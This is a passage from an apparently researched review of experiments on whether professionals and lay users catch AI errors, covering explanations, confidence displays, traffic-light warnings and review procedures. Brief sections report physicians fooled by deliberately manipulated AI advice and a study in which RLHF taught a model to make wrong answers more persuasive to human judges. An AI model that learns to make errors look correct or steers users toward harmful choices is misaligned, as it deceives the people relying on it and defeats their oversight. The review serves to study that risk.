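| Recovery rate of the whole group | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Right rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the "highly sensitive" patients recover more often only because the physician gives them an effective drug more often. If she simply compares the two groups, the AI therefore appears to have been right. To discover the mistake, she has to compare only the treated patients across the two groups, who recover equally often.

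A physician who always followed the labels would never see evidence against them. She would treat all the "highly sensitive" patients, 70 per cent of whom would recover, and none of the others, 20 per cent of whom would recover. Her records would make the label look like an excellent predictor of recovery. An auditor with only those records couldn't find the fault either, because they would include no untreated "highly sensitive" patients and no treated patients from the other group.

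The second experiment needs a further explanation, because the drug had no effect and both groups recovered equally often. However, about twice as many patients in the "highly sensitive" group took the drug and then got better. Vinas and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people overestimate a treatment's effect when both the treatment and recovery are common. The physicians also had good evidence that the drug was useless but did not use it properly. On average, they left 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and about 13 of those recovered anyway, yet they rated the drug at 47 for this group.

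In the first experiment, the average physician saw only three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group. With so few, even a good statistician would have had a shaky estimate of the drug's effect and might sensibly have given the AI's label some weight. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to an apparently authoritative system could be a reasonable response to an unfamiliar disease. They had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the system, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the physicians' decisions better than their ratings, because a doctor can follow a protocol and still notice that untreated patients are doing just as well.

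No physician could have recognised a wrong label while looking at a single patient. Outcome feedback could show physicians only that the labels as a whole were useless, and only if they were willing to act against them often enough. With a real drug and disease, doing so would sometimes mean withholding a treatment the doctor believes in.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) made learning easier still by telling participants after each case whether the AI had been right. They asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject an AI recommendation in each of 21 short cases. Ten recommendations were right and eleven were wrong. Participants gained points for good decisions and lost the same number for bad ones.

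Participants accepted 50 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 per cent of the right ones, though the second figure includes some cases in which time ran out before the participant chose. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41 per cent) accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came after four right ones and before any feedback about an error. The acceptance rate for wrong recommendations over the whole run was no lower, so there is no sign of a large improvement, although the cases differed and some participants may have learned something.

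On the bell-curve model of suspicion described earlier, these rates imply that wrong recommendations looked about one standard deviation more suspicious than right ones. If both kinds of mistake counted equally, an ideal participant with the same ability to tell them apart would have been more suspicious, catching about 72 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejecting about 35 per cent of the right ones. But she would still have made good decisions only 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 66 per cent that participants achieved. Their main difficulty was therefore telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Feedback can teach people how often an AI is wrong without giving them the medical knowledge to recognise which recommendations are wrong.

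Participants had some sense of which recommendations were wrong. Before receiving any feedback on a case, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale than their trust in correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

Users also have to decide what an error on one task implies about another. Language models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, and someone who has watched a model fail at a simple task might reasonably become more careful with it on difficult ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults, who were not chosen for any professional skill. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five, either the simplest or the most complex.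 Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where they earned 50 cents for each success.

The average bid fell as people saw more errors, from 27 cents after one to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. How surprising the errors were hardly affected bids. The average was 23 cents when the errors had been on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they had been on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

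Participants may also have reacted too little to the errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had observed, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Their bids dropped by 6 cents, rather than 20. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own ability.

### Errors that are made convincing

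Most planted errors replace a right answer with a wrong one, but someone who wanted to cause harm could choose the error more carefully. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read written cases about critically ill neurological patients with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent when the advice was not steered. Only 2 of the 225 detected that the advice had been manipulated.

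The physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, so many of them must have resisted the advice without realising that anything was wrong with the system. Perhaps they disagreed with it on medical grounds and did not consider why the system had given it. This protects their own patients but not those of other doctors, because a physician who sees only a poor suggestion has no reason to report an attack.

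Errors can become more convincing without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models to produce answers that human judges approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long text or its solutions to programming problems were right. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about the text and by 18 for the programming problems.

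These models were small by today's standards, and we can't infer from the result how often current systems produce wrong answers that look right. The mechanism is still a reason for concern, because training on judges' approval discourages only the errors they can recognise and rewards the others as if they were right answers.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers can recognise 60 of them. Training then removes 50 of those 60 and no others. The model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers recognise only 10 of the remaining 50, so the detection rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Reviewers still miss the same 40 errors, because training removed only errors they would have caught anyway. Wen and colleagues found a worse result, in which their model became more persuasive but no more accurate.

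### When professionals resist or correct the AI

In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists judged images with AI advice. They relied more on right advice than on wrong advice, but relied mostly on themselves. Choudhury and colleagues contrast this with their own study, in which participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. One likely reason for the difference is that the dermatologists were specialists doing a familiar task, whereas most of the participants in the Choudhury study were nurses reading short primary care cases.

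Professionals who rely on themselves also forgo correct advice when the AI is good. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 per cent with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Physicians who ignore an AI's errors do not necessarily recognise them as errors, because they may be ignoring its right answers as well.

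The most encouraging evidence comes from law. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied cases in which a company sues someone over a debt and asks to win automatically because the defendant never responded. A court is supposed to check that the company's paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers built an assistant that judges whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages in the case file that it based its judgement on. They asked 66 law students to review 12 real cases each, some with the assistant and some without it. The errors in the assistant's advice were its own mistakes, not ones the researchers had planted.

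Students who used the assistant were 26 per cent faster. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for students without it and 93 per cent for the assistant alone. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The assistant was wrong on about 7 per cent of the decisions, so catching more than half of its errors should have put the students at least 3.6 percentage points ahead of it. They were only about one point ahead. They must have lost the rest by rejecting correct recommendations or by running out of time, since the software recorded unfinished items as satisfied. Counting only the errors they caught would considerably overstate how much their review improved the decisions.

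Even so, review worked here, probably because checking was easy. If the assistant gives December as the date of a debtor's last payment, the student can open the quoted page and look. For each requirement, the students followed only a few wrong recommendations where unaided students got the answer right.

The students could spend up to ten minutes on a case, while the attorneys who do this work in Los Angeles spend about four. In a sample of 92 requests there, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Reviewers under such time pressure might benefit more from an assistant than the students did, but they might also open the quoted pages less often.

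### Limits of the design

The high rates of planted errors could inflate detection, as the threshold model predicts. The AI's advice was wrong in 30 per cent of the mammograms, half of the cases given to the affected physicians in Pakistan, and 52 per cent of the cases that mostly nurses reviewed. If only 2 per cent of recommendations were wrong and a missed error were 13 times as bad as a false override, a reviewer as good as those nurses at telling right recommendations from wrong would catch only about 19 per cent of the errors at the ideal threshold. How far the experiments overstate detection in ordinary work depends on whether participants noticed the error rate, which is doubtful for a physician who saw only six cases.

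Short written cases probably bias the results in the other direction. A doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, order a test, ask a colleague or wait until the next morning. In most of these experiments she has only a few paragraphs and must answer at once, so she cannot detect some errors that she could have caught on the ward. Many experiments also make participants either accept or reject the advice. Choudhury and colleagues cite earlier research on intensive-care clinicians who often followed part of an AI's advice, rejected another part, or put off acting on it.

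Experimenters also decide how convincing the planted errors are. They could get a high detection rate from almost anyone by planting crude errors, or a low rate from experts by planting subtle ones, so the rate depends on the errors as much as on the reviewers. The court study and the discharge trial avoid this problem by using the AI's own mistakes, but then someone has to find those mistakes. In the court study, the right answer was whatever at least two of three trained law students had decided, so the answer key would omit any defect that two of them overlooked.

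The participants are not always typical professionals either. Vinas and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues recruited clinicians through online panels and relied on participants' own descriptions of their jobs, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The experiments described here provide especially little evidence about how long it lasts. The physicians in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes and the law students for four hours, so neither study could show whether people get better or worse at noticing errors after a year with the same system.

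## Experiments with explanations, sources and confidence displays

In many of the experiments described so far, people saw a recommendation without any explanation of how the system had reached it, so they had little to reason about. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights the part of the image it relied on, a doctor can look there herself. If the highlighted part is an artefact outside the lung, she has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

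Explanations might also stop people from rejecting correct advice. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a program that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it had detected more arrests than the dispatchers had, and sooner. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those without them. The program gave no reasons, so the dispatchers could not tell whether an alert was right. Hildt thinks this could have been an important reason for their reluctance, although nobody has studied why they held back. Poor training or the program's many false alerts may also have contributed.

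This is a strong case for explanations if they help dispatchers tell true alerts from false ones. If explanations only made dispatchers more willing to act, dispatchers would also send more ambulances to people who didn't need them.

### When an explanation lets the user check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. Suppose an AI system's answer is that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze herself to check this. If the system draws the route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where it does, so together they can do better than either would alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is.

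The check can confirm that a route exists but can't rule one out, because the maze may have another route even if the line crosses a wall. Its usefulness also depends on the question. If the user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, she learns little about the other two from a line to one of them.

A citation can make an answer easy to check. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the user can verify the answer in seconds. Highlighting can fail on other tasks. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A system wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, but the user has to read to the end of the review to discover the mistake.

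No explanation can let the doctor check the drug forecast in this way. A program might show that it gave most weight to the patient's age and her response to an earlier drug. That could expose a mistake in the data, such as a wrong age. But if the data are correct and the reasons make medical sense, the doctor still doesn't know whether this patient will respond. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, which depends partly on circumstances that the judge can't observe and that aren't available to the model as data.

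A bad explanation doesn't show that the answer is wrong either, because a system can reach the right answer for a wrong reason. A user who notices the poor reasoning may then reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer herself.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In all five tests where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already available, so a prediction made in advance would be a stricter test.

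The maze example resembles an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of the explanations and the payment for correct answers, and found that all three affected over-reliance. Highlighting a path reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where it saved people a lot of work, but not in easy ones, as the checking rule described earlier would predict.

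### Explanations that make wrong advice more persuasive

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51 per cent of the time by themselves and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often could have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong.

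Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer.

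People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on every task, but explanations added no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so they often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also tried to make the explanations less one-sided. In a small pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers led to less over-reliance than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer, but people's overall accuracy was lower. In the main study, one version showed the evidence for both answers only when the AI had low confidence. This did not significantly improve accuracy either, and it would not help when the AI was confident but wrong, because people would see only the evidence for the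 wrong answer.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether it helps to show people exactly how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

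The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model put their prices much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected these predictions less than those who could not, even though seeing the weights of a model with only two features made people better at guessing what it would predict.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared among participants who saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Such a message could help in practice, but only if someone knows in advance which cases are unusual. It would not help with an ordinary-looking apartment whose price depended on something missing from the data, such as a noisy neighbour.

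These participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar or low-stakes tasks, but clinicians did not do much better in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw image explanations highlighting parts of the X-ray.

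The researchers also built models with a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At best, the explanations prevented about a fifth of this loss, even though the bias followed a simple rule.

One reason may be that the clinicians didn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models to use shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. For example, an X-ray program might learn to recognise a label used by a hospital with many very sick patients. They found that three kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing shortcuts the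 user did not already suspect. The explanations did especially badly with shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some also suggested that a model was using a shortcut when it was not.

This weakens the lung-scan example, because an artefact outside the lung is an unusually obvious sign of a problem. If a model relies on image texture, the highlighted area may lie inside the lung where a tumour could plausibly be, giving the doctor no reason to object.

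### What heat maps and percentages mean

Users can also misunderstand what an explanation shows. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. A bright area may have contributed for some reason other than disease, but users can easily mistake it for the place where the disease is.

Hildt describes a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each model classified more than 82 per cent of its test scans correctly. The researchers then used a program called LIME to estimate which parts of the brain each model had relied on. LIME highlighted some areas for all three models, but it also highlighted areas unique to each. If the highlighted areas were just the damaged ones, the three maps should have agreed much more closely. The maps may also misrepresent what the models used, because LIME builds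 a simpler approximation of each model.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested heat maps and confidence percentages with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI had done well on its original test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Participants judged each image first alone, then with a heat map. Later they saw the AI's diagnosis of the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer.

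| | Correct before any AI feedback | Correct after the heat map | Correct after the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Before seeing any feedback, both groups did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong, so they could have made up for many of its errors. But their accuracy on those examinations fell after they saw its output. It fell more among students, who also reported changing their minds more often.

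The drops on examinations where the AI was wrong could be due to chance, since each participant saw only three examinations. The first and last columns aren't fully comparable, because participants judged single images at first and a whole examination at the end. Someone might miss a fracture on one view and see it on the next without help from the AI. Many participants also used their phones, which are much worse for reading X-rays than hospital screens.

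The heat maps had a clearer effect on examinations that showed an abnormality. Average accuracy on these fell from about 66 per cent to 58 per cent after participants saw the map, then rose to 72 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. This may be because participants saw the map before they knew which diagnosis it belonged to. A bright patch over a wrist could have drawn their attention to the wrong place or left them unsure what the AI had found there.

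The percentages could also mislead. In one examination with an abnormality, the AI was 99.3 per cent confident in the wrong diagnosis, while in another it was 83.6 per cent confident in the right one. A user could easily take 99.3 per cent to mean that the AI is almost never wrong about images like this. But the figure came from a model trained on different images, and nobody had shown that it matched how often the model was right on these. (Later sections discuss how systems compute such values.)

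Users could also mistake the percentage for a measure of severity, as the nurse did with the deterioration score. In this study, a higher abnormality score means only that the model found stronger signs of an abnormality, so an obvious but minor fracture could score higher than a serious one that is hard to see.

A display could state that its score measures the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the injury. That might prevent the second mistake, but it wouldn't help with the examination at 99.3 per cent, because a user who understood what the number was supposed to mean would still have no way of knowing that it was wrong.

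### Reasons, sources and stated uncertainty in language models

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose for almost any answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) examined which features of these reasons correlate with right answers and which correlate with people's trust. They organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer. The organisers wrote questions that were difficult for both people and AI.

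The teams did well overall. Players were right 43 per cent of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82 per cent afterwards. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have made them right 78 per cent of the time, but they couldn't have known in advance which answer was better. They switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in only 1.7 per cent of the cases where they could have.

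The researchers then measured 57 features of each explanation. The best predictors of a right answer included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (which predicted correctness 76 per cent of the time) and how coherent its reasoning was (72 per cent). Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (which predicted their choice 70 per cent of the time) and how closely its wording resembled the question (66 per cent). Only one feature, whether the explanation tied its answer to specific evidence in the question, was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

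A language model can easily add quotations and repeat the words of the question even when its answer is wrong. A language model also rated the explanations for the other two features, understanding and coherence, but a player with thirty seconds and no knowledge of the subject might not be able to judge either. The study was observational, so it cannot show that adding evidence to an explanation would lead people to choose better. For example, systems may cite evidence more often on questions that are easy for them.

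Still, the examples fit the argument about verification. In one round, the AI system Magicarp gave the same answer as the players, with 95 per cent confidence. Another system gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence, but its explanation cited the text of the question. The players switched to the second answer, which was right. In another round, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93 per cent confidence. Anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could see that the answer was element 7, nitrogen.

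The confidence scores were much less useful, because different people had built the 16 AI systems and 90 per cent from one did not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. When players based their choice on the scores, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time, though this figure is rough because they did so in only about 2 per cent of decisions. In a different part of the game, where AI systems could answer without consulting the players, one was 90 per cent confident that the answer to a question about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat was Willy Wonka. The correct answer was Christ, and the players immediately stopped that system from answering alone.

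Agreement from an AI system could also falsely reassure the players. When their own answer was wrong and one of the two systems agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other system's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time, even though they had asked for a second opinion.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model with or without explanations and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues found with older systems. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

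Sources make an answer easier to check, but only if the user opens them and they contain what she needs. A link can reassure her even when the page does not support the sentence it is attached to. An accurate citation can also omit the most important fact. If an AI assistant quotes a real ruling correctly, a lawyer who opens the link will find nothing wrong, even if a higher court later overturned the ruling. She would have to search for the later decision herself.

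The law students who reviewed default judgments had less of this problem because they had a fixed list of requirements and the whole case file. A person who asks an open question about medicine or law may not know what a complete answer would contain.

A language model's answers can also include phrases that express doubt. In "*I'm Not Sure, But...*", an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the system used first-person phrases such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, though they still accepted some wrong answers from the system. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The wording of a warning therefore matters, but a system can warn users only about errors it has some indication of.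 When it gives no warning, users who have got used to seeing them may take the absence of one as a sign that the answer is correct.

A warning light can reduce the number of errors reviewers catch if it misses too many of them. Suppose reviewers catch 40 per cent of a system's errors without a light. With one, they check flagged outputs more carefully and catch 80 per cent of the errors in them, but they relax about the rest and catch only 10 per cent. If the light flags 60 of every 100 errors, reviewers catch 52 of the 100, up from 40. If it flags only 30, they catch 31, fewer than they did without the light.

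Even in the first case, reviewers catch only 4 of the remaining 40 errors. They would have caught 16 without the light if those errors were as easy to spot as the others. A hospital that measured only the total would see the improvement but not this drop.

### A traffic light for medical advice

The trial by Qazi and colleagues tested a display of this kind with 72 physicians trained to use language models. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

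The accuracy figure was meant to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The light, according to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, depends on three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), which each rate their confidence in the recommendation. It is red if their average rating is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average is higher than that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three models are completely confident.

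Physicians who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is among the better evidence that a display can help professionals when some of the advice is wrong, because the researchers assigned physicians to groups at random and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

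If all six cases counted equally and the whole benefit came from the three flawed recommendations, physicians gained about 15 points on those. But the lights may also have made physicians doubt sound recommendations. If that lowered their scores on those cases by 3 points, they must have gained about 18 points on the flawed ones. The loss on sound recommendations would matter much more in ordinary use, where far fewer recommendations are wrong. If 10 per cent were wrong and the gains and losses per case stayed the same, the display would lower the average score by about 1 point.

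The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, since the same physicians saw both. The accuracy figure may have worked against its purpose. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a score of, say, 90 per cent on standard tests would have made the recommendations look far more reliable than they were. A hospital could have the same problem if its patients differed from the cases in the tests.

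The planted errors probably made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted mistakes into recommendations that ChatGPT might otherwise have got right, so three capable models had a good chance of detecting them. ChatGPT's own mistakes would be harder to detect. One of the three rating models, GPT-5.1, belongs to the same family as ChatGPT's model, so the flaw that produces a wrong answer may also make GPT-5.1 confident in it. The other two come from different companies but may have been trained on many of the same medical texts.

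Using three models protects against a mistake that only one of them makes, because a single low rating prevents a green light, but it doesn't help if all three make the same mistake. Qazi and colleagues planned to keep a standard safety warning on the screen even when the light was green. But a physician who sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis has less reason to check the diagnosis than one who sees it alone.

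## Experiments with changed review procedures

Some researchers change what the reviewer does rather than what she sees. For example, she might judge the case before seeing the AI's answer, or handle only part of the case. Such a procedure achieves complementary performance only if the reviewer and the AI together outperform both the AI alone and an unaided person.

### What a new procedure has to beat

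*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07).

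The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the signal detection account, since someone who can't do the task has little evidence for telling when the AI is wrong.

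Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations showed performance losses when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and possible gains when they created something (g = 0.19, which could be chance). Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis provides little evidence about other arrangements.

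Some of the loss comes from people overriding correct AI advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it and underestimate the AI's accuracy.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI systems, notes that the 2022–23 experiments in the analysis showed no overall effect. A later update suggests that this did not mean the problem was going away. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI and found a g of −0.35 across 171 comparisons of human-AI teams with the better of the human or the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

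AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different family checked another sample. The researchers acknowledge that models from different families can make similar errors, so mistakes that both models missed may remain in the estimate.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which made participants decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

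*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that she was not engaged. The scenario contained the evidence against this, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

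One group recorded an answer before seeing the advice and another saw the advice first. Six of the twelve recommendations were misleading. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's choices.

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
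| Right answer after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

After misleading advice, the teachers who judged first did about as well as a third group that worked without AI, while those who saw the advice first did worse. Judging first therefore seems to have preserved the teachers' own accuracy without improving it. Still, in about one case in ten, a teacher who had been right at first switched to a wrong answer after misleading advice. The student radiographers described earlier also judged first, but their accuracy fell on examinations that the AI got wrong.

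The small difference in accuracy after good advice could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of roughly 12 percentage points. In ordinary use, as few as 2 per cent of recommendations could be misleading. The 16-point gain on those would then raise average accuracy by only 0.3 points, and a one-point loss on the rest would outweigh it.

The teachers who judged first did not take longer, perhaps because Yan asked the other group to reread each scenario before giving a final answer. At work, however, judging first means fully assessing every case, which may use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

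### Giving people part of the task

A reviewer who does only the part of the work that the AI is bad at may not need to see its overall answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It passed about a fifth of the subtasks, those with its lowest-confidence answers, to a person and then combined all the answers. Other participants saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with explanations.

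| | Correct when the AI was right (46 questions) | Correct when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers shown | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Only the rise to 60.9 per cent was statistically significant. Participants who saw the two answers adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Splitting the question didn't produce this over-reliance, but it didn't help people catch errors either.

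Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to people answering subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they also describe an interface that displayed the model's proposed answer to each subtask, so the experiment did not test people working without those answers.

The experiment did reveal a danger in splitting up the task. Seventeen of the questions required spotting deception, such as deciding whether an AI in a conversation had a hidden aim. A majority of unaided participants got 9 of these right, while the split procedure got none. The model had divided up the surface content, such as some gardening advice, so nobody had the job of checking whether the speaker was being deceptive.

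On questions about long texts, the score rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent with the split procedure. The model also scored 62.5 per cent by itself, and it passed only 0.5 per cent of those subtasks to people, so most of the gain probably came from the model.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise asked people. On the 280 sentences that went to people, the best form of help was to show the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. With this evidence, people were right 79 per cent of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, up from 71 per cent without help. When the hidden verdict was wrong, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent without help,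 a difference that could be due to chance.

Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85 per cent when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided participants when it was wrong. Withholding the verdict lost some of the benefit of good advice but protected people against bad advice.

In a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice at checking facts, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, also lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences in that round.

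The arrangement also left about 125 of the AI's errors unreviewed, because they were on sentences where the AI was confident. In total, the AI was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences.

### Adding an independent reader

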